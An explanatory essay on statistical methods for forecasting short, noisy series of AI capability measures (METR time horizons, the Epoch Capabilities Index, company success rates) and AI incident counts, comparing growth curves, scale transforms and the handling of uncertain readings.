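# Choosing forecasting methods for short series on AI progress and AI incidents

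## The data and the choice a forecaster faces

A time series is a set of measurements of one quantity, arranged by date, and forecasting it means estimating its values after the last date. Meteorologists and electricity companies do this with thousands of readings. People who forecast AI progress, or the harm that AI systems cause, usually have between ten and about a hundred, most of them noisy. Many equations fit so few points about equally well, but their forecasts for three years ahead can differ by a factor of a hundred. Any such forecast therefore depends heavily on which equation the forecaster chooses.

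### Four kinds of series

The simplest kind of data is a score, the percentage of a set of tasks that an AI system completes. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks made for this purpose, but a company can also score its systems on its own work. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the estimated success rate of the company's coding agents rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October on research tasks that take a human two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. Monthly readings over that period would make a series of eight points.

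A benchmark score is no longer informative once AI systems get nearly everything right. A capability index avoids this problem by combining results from many benchmarks into one number per AI model. The research organisation Epoch AI maintains one, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses a version that goes back to March 2022. The index has few data points, so Epoch AI started its forecasting tests with the data up to June 2024 to give each curve at least four or five points to fit.

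Time horizons come from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve for each AI model that relates its chance of success to that time. The model's time horizon is the task length at which its chance of success is 50%, so each model gives one point in the series. In January 2026, METR re-estimated 14 models on a new set of 228 tasks (METR, 2026), and 11 of the 14 had been the best available at release. The older version of the series had 33 models from 2019 to 2025, of which 17 had been the best at release.

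The fourth kind of series counts the reported harms of some type in each month. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes two such series from the AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely on media reports. The first has 75 incidents with autonomous vehicles over the 128 months from July 2014 to February 2025, and 57% of those months had none. The second has 296 incidents with deepfakes (synthetic images, audio or video of real people) over the 103 months from March 2017 to September 2025. These series have more points than the other kinds, but a month with a count of zero or one carries little information.

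### Few points, uncertain points, a moving process

With so little data, a few additional points can change which account of the past looks right. METR spent eleven weeks in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up research at the AI company Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the main estimate, that since October 2025 the company's own capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator thezvi pointed out that the public AI models alone are also consistent with a single jump at the release of Claude Mythos and no other change in the rate. He thinks that adding a few unreleased internal models to the chart rules this out. The two readings lead to different forecasts, because growth returns to the old rate after a single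 jump, while a lasting increase in the rate keeps widening the gap from the old trend. Outsiders can check only part of the wider case because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Each point also carries measurement error, which is large in the time-horizon series. METR's January estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. The change of task set raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and lowered the estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57%. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, and the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less. The strongest systems now fail few of the tasks, so these errors are worst at the newest end of the series, where a forecaster most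 needs accuracy. METR has warned since May 2026 that its task set gives unreliable values above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI R&D were getting harder to measure.

If all the human completion times are too long by the same factor, every time horizon is too long by that factor, but the doubling time and the growth forecast based on it are unchanged. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertain human times. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variant, though a systematic error as large as the spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that grows or shrinks with task length is more harmful because it could distort the doubling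 time. This could happen if METR had hired stronger experts for the harder tasks, for instance, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test this.

The time-horizon scale may also be uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) used 26 AI systems and METR's 228 tasks to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI varies with the time humans take to do it. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. A jump from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. In January, METR estimated time horizons of about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so some of the fast growth between them may come from the scale.

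The process that generates the data also changes. Epoch AI compared eight curves on four capability measures. On three of the measures, the best forecasts came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models (AI models that produce intermediate steps before they answer) and one for the rest. Reasoning models had jumped ahead once and then improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, built from the coding benchmark WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, but Epoch AI had little chance of detecting a break because it had only about a year of results from before reasoning models.

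Incident series also shift, and the shifts can show up late in raw counts. Abraham and colleagues dated a lasting rise in deepfake risk to March 2022, after adjusting for media attention and the spread of the tools, but the raw monthly counts stayed near zero until 2023. Their adjustment uses rough proxies, such as the popularity of software repositories, so the exact month is somewhat uncertain. Even so, a forecaster who extended the raw counts at the end of 2022 would have missed the surge that followed.

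### Basic vocabulary and a worked example

The word "model" has two meanings in this field. It can refer to an AI system such as GPT-5, called an AI model, or to a forecasting model, which is an equation or procedure that uses past values to predict future ones. Candidate models are the forecasting models a forecaster chooses among. One example is the straight line y = a + bt, where y is the measured quantity and t is time. The forecaster estimates the parameters a and b from the data, usually by least squares, which means finding the values that minimize the sum of squared residuals. A residual is the observed value minus the value on the fitted curve.

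The lead time of a forecast is the time between the last observation and the date being forecast. A point forecast gives a single number for that date, and a prediction interval gives a range meant to contain the future observation with a stated probability, often 95%. An interval around a growth rate, such as METR's 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023, describes uncertainty about a parameter and, unlike a prediction interval, leaves out how far the next AI model may fall from the trend.

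The simplest method is the persistence forecast, which has no parameters to estimate and predicts that every future value will equal the last one observed. It serves as a minimum standard, because a method that cannot beat it at a given lead time adds nothing at that lead time. If a series has a steady trend, the persistence forecast falls further behind the actual values with each step ahead. In a monthly incident count without a trend, it carries all the noise of the last month into the forecast, so the average of several months usually does better.

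An invented series shows how more elaborate methods can go wrong. Suppose an index truly rises by 4 points every half-year, from 100, and each reading has an error of at most 1 point. The first six readings are 101, 103, 108, 112, 115 and 121. A forecaster who does not know the true process fits a straight line, a quadratic curve (which adds a term in t²) and a quartic curve (which adds terms up to t⁴). The seventh reading is 123, and the eleventh, two and a half years after the sixth, is 141.

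| Candidate model | Parameters | Sum of squared residuals | Forecast one step ahead (observed: 123) | Forecast five steps ahead (observed: 141) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 0 | not applicable | 121 | 121 |
| Straight line | 2 | 4.0 | 124 | 140 |
| Quadratic | 3 | 2.3 | 126 | 151 |
| Quartic | 5 | 0 | 138 | 616 |

The quartic passes through all six readings exactly but gives an absurd forecast because it overfits. Its extra parameters fit the measurement errors as well as the trend, and the resulting bends grow rapidly beyond the last reading. A straight line is a quadratic whose t² term is zero, so a least-squares quadratic always fits at least as well as the line. A smaller sum of squared residuals is therefore weak evidence that a more flexible curve will forecast well.

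Prediction intervals make part of this danger visible. For a straight line with independent, normally distributed errors, the interval at a future time t₀ is

ŷ ± q · s · √(1 + 1/n + (t₀ − t̄)² / S)

Here ŷ is the point forecast, n is the number of readings, t̄ is their average time, and S is the sum of the squared distances of their times from t̄. The symbol s is the typical size of a residual, and q is a multiplier that depends on the chosen probability and on the number of readings minus the number of fitted parameters. Under the square root, the 1 accounts for the error of the future reading, 1/n for uncertainty about the level of the line, and the last term, which grows with the lead time, for uncertainty about its slope. In the example, the line's 95% interval is 124 ± 3.8 one step ahead and 140 ± 5.8 five steps ahead. The same calculation for the quadratic gives 126 ± 5.7 and 151 ±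 25.

Each of these intervals assumes that its own curve is the right one. If the index had been speeding up, the line would have given a narrow interval in the wrong place, and a forecaster could not have told from six readings which curve was right. Always choosing the simplest curve does not solve this problem, because in Epoch AI's comparison the single straight line forecast best on WeirdML V2 but lost on the other three measures.

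### The next release and the years after it

In the table, persistence beats the quadratic one step ahead but loses to it five steps ahead. Such reversals are common because the main source of error changes with lead time. Soon after the last observation, the trend has changed the series little, so most of the error comes from noise. Several years out, a small error in the growth rate outweighs the noise, and the process itself may have changed.

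In METR's January figures, the doubling time was about 196 days over the whole series since 2019, 131 days for AI models since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. Starting from the 320 minutes of Claude Opus 4.5, these rates imply time horizons of roughly 440, 520 and 650 minutes after three months. All three values lie inside the interval for Opus 4.5, so one new measurement would hardly help to distinguish the rates. After three years, the rates imply about 250, 1,800 and 28,000 hours. A forecaster interested in the next release should therefore focus on the quality of the last few measurements and can nearly ignore the choice of doubling time, but that choice matters more than the measurements for a plan that reaches to 2029.

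The shape of the curve matters in the same way. A straight line through OpenAI's two figures for two-to-four-hour tasks rises by a little over 3 percentage points a month. It gives a plausible 49% for November 2026 but passes 100% early in 2028, which is impossible for a success rate. A curve that flattens towards a ceiling avoids this problem, but the forecaster must then estimate the ceiling from data well below it.

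"The next release" is also an awkward lead time because releases come at irregular intervals. In a series that keeps only record-breaking AI models, the next point is always above the last one, so a persistence forecast of it is always too low. A persistence forecast of the best score three months from now, however, will be exactly right if no model sets a new record by then. Epoch AI tested its curves both on the next point and on all points within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. Its main test used six months, a compromise between real forecasting and the short span of the data. The results give little direct evidence about which curve to trust three or five years ahead.

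### The order of decisions

The forecaster first prepares the data by deciding what counts as one point, what scale to use, and which AI models or incidents to include. The forecaster should then list the candidate forecasting models before seeing how any of them turns out, since a long enough search will always find a curve that fits. Scoring compares how well the candidates fit and penalizes extra parameters. Testing is more demanding because the forecaster must hold back the later data, forecast them from the earlier data, and measure the errors at the lead time of interest.

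Even a candidate method that passes may rely on data from a period that is over, so the forecaster checks for breaks and decides how much of the past to use. If several candidates remain, combining their forecasts may be safer than picking one. When a series is too short to estimate its growth rate or ceiling, the forecaster can, as a last resort, borrow evidence from related series or from fields with longer records. A forecaster who finds a break late may have to return to the list of candidates, and a revision of the data, such as METR's new task set, means reconsidering every decision after the first.

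## Turning benchmark results into a series

A forecaster can turn one set of benchmark results into quite different series, which then lead to different forecasts. On METR's old tasks, the doubling time for AI models since 2023 was 165 days. In January 2026, METR got 131 days with its new tasks and a slightly different set of AI models. The forecasting model was the same both times, but the shorter doubling time gives a forecast more than three times as high after three years.

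### Scales for scores and task lengths

The logit transform keeps forecasts of a success rate between 0% and 100%. It replaces a success rate p with the natural logarithm of its odds:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The logit is 0 at 50% and has no upper or lower limit. The forecaster fits a line to the logits and converts the result back to a percentage with the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). OpenAI's success rates of 23% in March 2026 and 46% in October, for example, have logits of −1.21 and −0.16, a rise of 0.15 a month. This line gives 50% for November 2026, almost the same as a straight line through the raw percentages. For March 2028, it gives 92%, while the line through the raw percentages is above 100%.

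The plain logit assumes that scores can range from 0% to 100%, but guessing raises the floor of a multiple-choice test and faulty questions lower the ceiling. For the WeirdML V2 benchmark, Epoch AI therefore subtracted the guessing rate from each score and divided by the distance between the guessing rate and the highest attainable score. If guessing yields 25% and the ceiling is 95%, a raw score of 60% becomes 50%. An error in the assumed ceiling changes the logit most for scores near the top. With the same guessing rate, a raw score of 93% has a corrected logit of 3.5 if the forecaster uses a ceiling of 95%, but 2.3 with a ceiling of 100%.

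The logit also magnifies noise in scores near 0% and 100%. On a test of 100 tasks, going from 50 to 51 successes raises the logit by 0.04, while going from 98 to 99 raises it by 0.70. A perfect score has no finite logit.

Time horizons have no upper limit, so a logarithm suits them. In base 2, each doubling adds exactly 1. Horizons of 30, 60, 120 and 240 minutes become 4.9, 5.9, 6.9 and 7.9, and if the AI models appeared at equal intervals, the four points lie on a straight line. The transform also changes how much each AI model counts in the fit. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is about 12 hours, and a 10% error in it is 72 minutes, about twenty times GPT-4's entire horizon. In a least-squares fit to minutes, the newest AI models would therefore far outweigh the early ones. On the log scale, a 10% error is the same size for every AI model.

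When METR averages several people's times for one task, it also works on the log scale by using the geometric mean. The arithmetic mean would give averages about 25% higher.

### Joining benchmarks into one index

Benchmarks saturate at different dates, so a long series needs a way to compare AI models that took different tests. Item response theory, a branch of statistics developed for human exams, offers one. Its two-parameter model gives the chance of a correct answer as

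P(correct) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the AI model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is the question's discrimination, or how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. An AI model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. If its ability is one unit above the difficulty, it succeeds 73% of the time when a is 1 and 88% when a is 2.

Suppose an early AI model scores 73% on benchmark A and a much later one scores 73% on the harder benchmark B. Neither took the other test, so their raw scores don't show how much the later one improved. An AI model released between them took both tests and scored 95% on A and 27% on B. If a is 1 for both benchmarks, the logits of these two scores are about 3 and −1. This intermediate AI model's ability is therefore 3 units above the difficulty of A and 1 unit below that of B, which makes B 4 units harder than A. With A's difficulty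 set to 0, the three AI models have abilities of 1, 3 and 5, from earliest to latest.

The result is sensitive to error because so few AI models took both benchmarks. If the middle AI model's true score on A were 93% or 97%, the gap between the benchmarks would be 3.6 or 4.5 units. An error in the gap would shift the estimated ability of every AI model that took only B by the same amount, so the index would show a false jump or stall around the time B replaced A. A real index has more overlap and estimates all the parameters together, so new results can also change the estimated abilities of older AI models.

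The Epoch Capabilities Index applies this idea to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. Its zero and unit are conventions, since adding the same constant to every ability and difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged. To make its separate index of mathematics benchmarks comparable with the main index, Epoch AI rescaled it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. Calling one AI model "10% better" than another on such a scale is meaningless, but differences in points can be compared.

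In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites a rule of thumb that about five points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon at 80% success. By that rule, a 20-point gain corresponds to a sixteenfold increase in the horizon. Commentators have used such conversions to extend the horizon series beyond what METR could measure. These extensions assume that the old relation still holds for stronger AI models.

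### Which AI models to include

Epoch AI prepared each of its series in four ways, which differ mainly in how they handle a burst of releases.

| Sampling | What enters the series | Effect of a burst |
|---|---|---|
| Records on release | Every AI model that beats all earlier ones | Each small record counts as a full point |
| Named flagships | Numbered main releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Minor variants drop out, but flagships released close together all count |
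| Daily best | The highest score so far, for every day | The burst counts only for the days it lasts, but quiet periods look like standstills |
| Daily interpolation | A straight line between successive records, with one value per day | The burst counts only for the days it lasts, and quiet periods keep a slope |

Suppose the ability of the best AI systems rises by one point a month, and companies release a new model every six months in the first year and every month in the second. The 14 records all lie on the true line, but 12 of them come from the second year, so any errors in that year would dominate a line fitted to the records. Using the best score so far on each day is worse because it creates a false acceleration of about a third. A straight line fitted to each year separately rises by 0.75 points a month in the first year and 0.99 in the second. Interpolating daily values between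 the records gives the correct slope in both years.

Each interpolated value depends on the next release's result, which nobody knew at the time, so a forecaster who tests a method on past data must cut the series at a release. Both daily series also turn a dozen or so releases into hundreds of values that are far from independent, so the usual formulas give prediction intervals that are much too narrow.

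Records tend to overstate ability, because an AI model can set one through a lucky measurement. If three equally capable AI models come out, the highest score will on average exceed their true ability by 0.85 standard errors. With ten models, it will exceed it by 1.5 standard errors. The record therefore tends to rise with more releases, even without progress. METR's measurement errors are large enough that it thinks it makes little sense to care whether an AI model is just below the previous best or 10% above it.

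Epoch AI's main conclusions held under all four methods. The choice of AI models mattered more in METR's study of Anthropic. In its documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic reported that progress had become 1.7 times as fast, while METR's figure was 1.9. METR attributed the difference to unreleased AI models it had added, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

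A published list can also have gaps. In August 2026, METR's tracker still had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, and METR warned readers not to treat it as a complete record of the most capable AI models.

### How modelling choices move a time horizon

METR's formula for time horizons closely resembles the item response model:

P(success) = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, h is the AI model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The logarithm of h corresponds to ability and the logarithm of t to difficulty. But METR takes difficulty from human times instead of estimating it from the AI results, and the slope varies by AI model instead of by question. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), so it is very sensitive to the slope. If the 50% horizon is 12 hours, the 80% horizon is 71 minutes when β is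 0.6 and three hours when β is 1.

The mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 affected this slope. The fitting procedure included regularisation, a penalty on large values of β, which made every curve too flat. A strong AI model succeeds at most tasks, so its curve falls to 50% only near the long end of the task set, and flattening the curve lengthens the horizon by pushing that point further out. For weak AI models, the penalty tended to shorten the horizon. The mistake raised recent values by up to 20% and lowered some early ones, which made growth look somewhat too fast.

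In a note published later that month, METR examined other modelling choices. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but AI models occasionally fail them, and the curve can fit those failures only by becoming flatter. To show the effect, METR changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. The estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered results were strictly better than the real ones.

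The note compares eleven alternatives to the standard fit. One uses the same slope for all AI models, others limit success on easy tasks to 99.5% or use curves with thicker tails, and several smooth the data without a fixed formula. For Opus 4.6, the estimated horizons differed by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% success and 2 at 80%. The estimates for most other AI models differed less. When METR left out one family of similar tasks at a time and predicted its results, the common slope did best, which suggests that a separate slope for each AI model adds more noise than information. Several other curves predicted about equally well, so this test cannot show which horizon is right.

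Errors in the human times may matter as much. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are more likely to be overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the strongest AI models. To gauge the effect, METR added noise to the task lengths, recorded how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This reduced Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes, but METR could not rule out a reduction of anywhere from 0% to 60%.

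METR ignores failed human attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. This choice has the opposite effect, as ErnestScribbler found that accounting for these failures raises the horizons by 28–47%.

### Why the tasks matter more

METR thinks the choice of tasks creates more uncertainty than any of these modelling decisions, often a factor of two in each direction. The roughly 230 tasks have to cover lengths from one second to more than 20 hours, and none is longer than 30 hours. Only 31 take eight hours or more, and METR measured human times for five of those and relies on estimates for the other 26. METR researcher Tom Cunningham has pointed out that a systematic error in these estimates could make METR misjudge how much progress accelerated in 2025.

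A handful of tasks can greatly change a model's measured time horizon. When METR removed the 15% of tasks that are public, most AI models' horizons changed by 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to a little over seven hours. Almost all of the drop came from the five tasks of RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, on which Opus 4.6 had done far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects the drop simply reflects how few tasks there are.

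The type of work matters even more than the particular tasks. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. Naam estimates that the task length at 80% success is about 16 minutes for OpenAI's real research work and 9 minutes for Google's. Benchmark-based estimates are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively, though the OpenAI figure includes his adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools.

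Company data carry a further risk because the mix of tasks can change. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code for systems that run finished AI models. If a series contained only these two types and the share of monitoring tasks rose from a fifth to three fifths, the overall success rate would rise from 36% to 57% without any improvement in the agents. A forecaster can guard against this by holding the mix fixed.

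### Uncertain readings at the end of the series

The newest results have the widest intervals and influence the trend most. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours. Because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, METR had little evidence for an upper limit.

Even a narrower interval has a large effect on the forecast. Suppose seven AI models appear four months apart and their horizons double each time, from 15 minutes to 16 hours. The last reading has an interval of 6.5 to 39 hours, a factor of six, and the others are exact. Moving the last reading from the bottom of its interval to the top changes the fitted doubling time from 4.6 months to 3.5. The forecast for three years after the last model then ranges from about 2,300 to 29,000 hours, a factor of 13. The forecaster can give uncertain readings less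 weight, but the forecast then depends more on older models and may miss a real change of pace. Weighting also does little to correct errors that the newest models share because they attempted the same few long tasks.

Some readings are only lower bounds. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker on 8 May 2026, it also added a warning about values above 16 hours. A cautious forecaster might record any value above that limit as "at least 16 hours". Treating it as exactly 16 hours creates a false slowdown. If the invented series continues with horizons of 32 and 64 hours, both recorded as 16, the fitted doubling time lengthens from 4 months to 4.9. Leaving out the high readings also biases the trend downwards when the data are noisy, because the remaining readings are those that happened to fall below the limit.

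Censored regression handles such data better. It evaluates a candidate model using the probability density of each exact reading and, for each lower bound, the probability that the value lies above it. Lower bounds can then provide evidence against slow growth, but they cannot show which of several fast rates is correct.

Only longer tasks can solve that problem. In mid-August, the tracker's log still ended with the May entry, but in November Kinniment and colleagues published new measurements. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about one work week and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months.

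A forecaster cannot simply append results from a revised set of tasks to the older series. METR's time horizons for GPT-4 (March 2023) and GPT-5 (August 2025) imply a doubling time of 6.2 months on its original tasks and 4.9 months on its January 2026 tasks. Combining GPT-4's old value with GPT-5's new one gives 5.5 months, which is correct for neither set. A single conversion factor cannot fix this, because the change of tasks lowered GPT-4's horizon and raised GPT-5's. The forecaster needs results for older models on the new tasks, but some of those models are no longer available to run.

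## Candidate growth curves and what short data can tell apart

After preparing the series, the forecaster lists the equations that might describe it. Most forecasts of AI progress use one of five curves. These curves can look almost the same over a short stretch of data, even though one levels off and another reaches infinity on a definite date.

### Five curves and their assumptions

In this table, y is the measured quantity, t is time, and the forecaster estimates the other letters from the data.

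| Curve | Equation | Parameters | Long-run behaviour | Assumption about AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | y = a + bt | 2 | Rises by the same amount every year | A year of work adds the same amount, however good AI already is |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | 4 | Yearly gains grow, but each doubling takes longer than the last | Better AI raises the yearly gain, though less than proportionally |
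| Exponential | y = a·e^(bt) | 2 | Doubles at fixed intervals without end | The yearly gain is proportional to the level reached |
| Logistic | y = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m))) | 3 | Flattens at the ceiling K | Growth is exponential at first, then some limit slows it |
| Hyperbolic | y = b / (t* − t) | 2 | Reaches infinity at time t* | AI speeds up its own development, so each doubling takes half as long as the last |

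A single growth equation connects these curves:

dy/dt = c · y^k

The left side is the speed of growth, c sets the overall pace, and k sets how strongly the current level feeds back into the speed. With k = 0 there is no feedback, so the curve is a straight line. A k of ½ gives a power law with p = 2, a k of 1 gives the exponential, and a k of 2 gives the hyperbola. With any k above 1, even 1.01, the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. Multiplying the exponential's speed by (1 − y/K), the fraction of the ceiling not yet reached, gives the logistic. The logistic grows fastest at half the ceiling, which it reaches at time m, its inflection point or midpoint.

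The same growth can be linear on one scale and exponential on another. A straight line through the logarithms of time horizons is an exponential in minutes. Epoch AI fitted its candidates to the log horizon, so the curve it calls exponential, y = a + b·e^(ct), is an exponential of an exponential in minutes. If the base-2 logarithm goes from 5 to 6, 8 and 12, the horizon goes from 32 minutes to 64, 256 and 4,096. On a capability index, even whether growth is linear depends on a convention. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares the Epoch Capabilities Index with IQ, where modelling assumptions determine the size of each step. Nguyen and Fithian think the key idea of METR's chart is to anchor capability to an external scale, human working time. That scale gives "exponential" a concrete meaning, although equal steps in working time are not equally hard for AI.

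Epoch AI did not include a logistic curve among its eight candidates. It restricted the smooth curves to constant or accelerating growth, for instance by requiring the t² term of the quadratic to be zero or positive. Only the two candidates made of separate straight lines could show a slowdown. Its evidence that progress has sped up since 2023 is therefore of little use for judging whether progress will level off.

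### Why early data cannot fix a ceiling

Far below its ceiling, a logistic is almost exactly an exponential:

y ≈ K · e^(−rm) · e^(rt)

The ceiling K and the midpoint m affect this expression only through the product K·e^(−rm). Early data can determine that product and the growth rate r, but not K and m separately, because a lower ceiling with an earlier midpoint can give the same product. For example, if the growth rate is 1, a curve with a ceiling of 100 and a midpoint of 4 has the same product as one with a ceiling of 70 and a midpoint of 4 + ln 0.7, or about 3.64.

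| Time | Ceiling 100, midpoint 4 | Ceiling 70, midpoint 3.64 | Exponential, no ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 4.7 | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 11.9 | 11.3 | 13.5 |
| 3 | 26.9 | 24.1 | 36.8 |
| 4 | 50.0 | 41.2 | 100 |
| 6 | 88.1 | 63.9 | 739 |

The two logistics differ by 5% at time 2, but a forecaster who also has to estimate the growth rate cannot rely even on that difference. With a rate of 1.026 and a slightly earlier midpoint, the curve with the lower ceiling matches the other exactly at times 0 and 2 and to within about 1% at time 1, but it still reaches only 65 at time 6. Differences of a few per cent in a time horizon are impossible to detect with intervals as wide as METR's.

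The ceiling begins to show only as the series approaches its midpoint, and a low final reading can then be mistaken for flattening. Benchmark scores are easier to fit because the forecaster knows the ceiling at least roughly, which leaves two parameters to estimate. Time horizons have no known comparable ceiling.

### A sigmoid through METR's time horizons

METR's standard forecast fits a straight line to the logarithms of the time horizons of record-setting AI models. The line explains 98% of the variance in those logarithms, which METR took as strong evidence of exponential growth. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that the same data support a coming plateau about as well. They fitted a logistic curve, a type of sigmoid (S-shaped curve), to the time horizons of METR's 15 record-setting models from GPT-2 (February 2019) to GPT-5.1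 Codex Max (November 2025). Its inflection point fell on 6 June 2025. They report that METR had also tried a sigmoid and found an inflection point far in the future.

Only three of the 15 models came out after the fitted inflection: Grok 4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. The evidence that growth had begun to slow therefore rests mostly on three noisy estimates.

The sigmoid's mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. If the horizons are in minutes, the typical errors are about 5 and 18 minutes. Both errors were measured on the data used to fit the curves, and the sigmoid has an extra parameter. The bigger problem is that Ge and colleagues fitted the sigmoid by minimizing squared errors in raw time, then compared the curves by the same measure, while METR had minimized squared errors in log time. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair.

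Predicting a horizon of zero for GPT-4 would add only about 1 to the mean squared error over 15 models in raw time, but would make the error infinite in log time. This difference can reverse the ranking of an exponential and a logistic curve, as an invented series of six AI models released at equal intervals shows. The exponential multiplies the horizon by 2.5 with each release, and the logistic has a ceiling of 200 minutes.

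| | Observed (minutes) | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Model 2 | 5 | 5 | 1.9 |
| Model 3 | 12 | 12.5 | 7.7 |
| Model 4 | 30 | 31.3 | 28.4 |
| Model 5 | 75 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Model 6 | 150 | 195 | 148 |
| Sum of squared errors in minutes | | 2,065 | 76 |
| Sum of squared errors in natural logs | | 0.07 | 3.2 |
| Forecast for model 7 | | 488 | 184 |

The logistic fits the data in minutes better than the exponential by a factor of 27, almost entirely because model 6 fell 23% short of the exponential curve. On a log scale, the exponential fits better by a factor of more than 40 because the logistic misses the first three models badly.

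The log scale suits METR's measurement errors better, since they are roughly proportional to the horizon, but it gives GPT-2 as much weight as GPT-5. The earliest horizons depend on very short tasks and may be a poor guide to the current pace. A fairer comparison would fit both curves on the log scale. The logistic could hardly fit worse, since with a distant ceiling it is practically an exponential, so it would need to fit enough better to justify its third parameter.

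Ge and colleagues also offer a mechanism for the plateau. They split capability into the ability of the base model and an extra contribution from reasoning:

h = γ₁ · B(t) · (1 + γ₂ · R(t))

Here h is the time horizon, and B and R are logistic functions of the release date, for base ability and reasoning respectively. For AI models without reasoning, the R term drops out. The formula multiplies B and R because reasoning is useless without a strong base model and amplifies a good one. This trend has six parameters, compared with two for METR's. The fitted inflection dates are 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning, the latter four months after the preprint. Nearly all record-setting AI models after November 2024 use reasoning, so there is little data on base ability alone after its supposed inflection.

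A theorem in the paper shows that when several such technologies mature at even intervals, their product grows exponentially until the first inflection. It then grows at an ever lower rate as each technology saturates, and flattens after the last. The plateau follows from assuming that the list of technologies is complete. Ge and colleagues accept that new breakthroughs could sustain exponential growth, and interpret METR's extrapolation as a bet that they will keep coming.

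The errors that Ge and colleagues report for different versions of the product depend on the fitting procedures as well as the curves. The mean squared error is 204 with logistic parts and 2,875 with exponential parts, more than eight times the 340 for METR's simple exponential. But the product with exponential parts contains that simple exponential as a special case, with γ₂ close to zero, so it could have come close to 340 under the same fitting rule. It did worse because Ge and colleagues fitted it to the AI models' success rates on individual tasks and then scored it on horizons.

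The version for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, has the firmer title *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. Its abstract still places the inflection in the past and disclaims any rigorous forecast, but it now also calls for stricter ways of evaluating AI forecasts.

### The fitted ceiling and later AI models

The inflection date limits how high the fitted ceiling can be. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection, and GPT-5 came out two months later, so the curve's value for GPT-5 is more than half the ceiling. METR's estimate for GPT-5 was about 138 minutes on the older tasks, which Ge and colleagues used. Their total squared error is so small that the curve must be within about 20 minutes of the estimate for each AI model. Half the ceiling is therefore below about 158 minutes, and the ceiling is below about five and a quarter hours.

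Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 AI models in the fit, already came close to that ceiling. *How to game the METR plot* gives its first estimate as 4 hours 49 minutes, but the interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Later AI models have results only on METR's newer tasks, where GPT-5's horizon is 55% longer than on the older ones. Raising the ceiling by the same factor gives at most about eight hours. METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 exceeded that, but the lower end of its interval did not, so even that result did not rule out the ceiling. If The Information is right that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about one work week, its horizon is roughly five times the eight-hour maximum.

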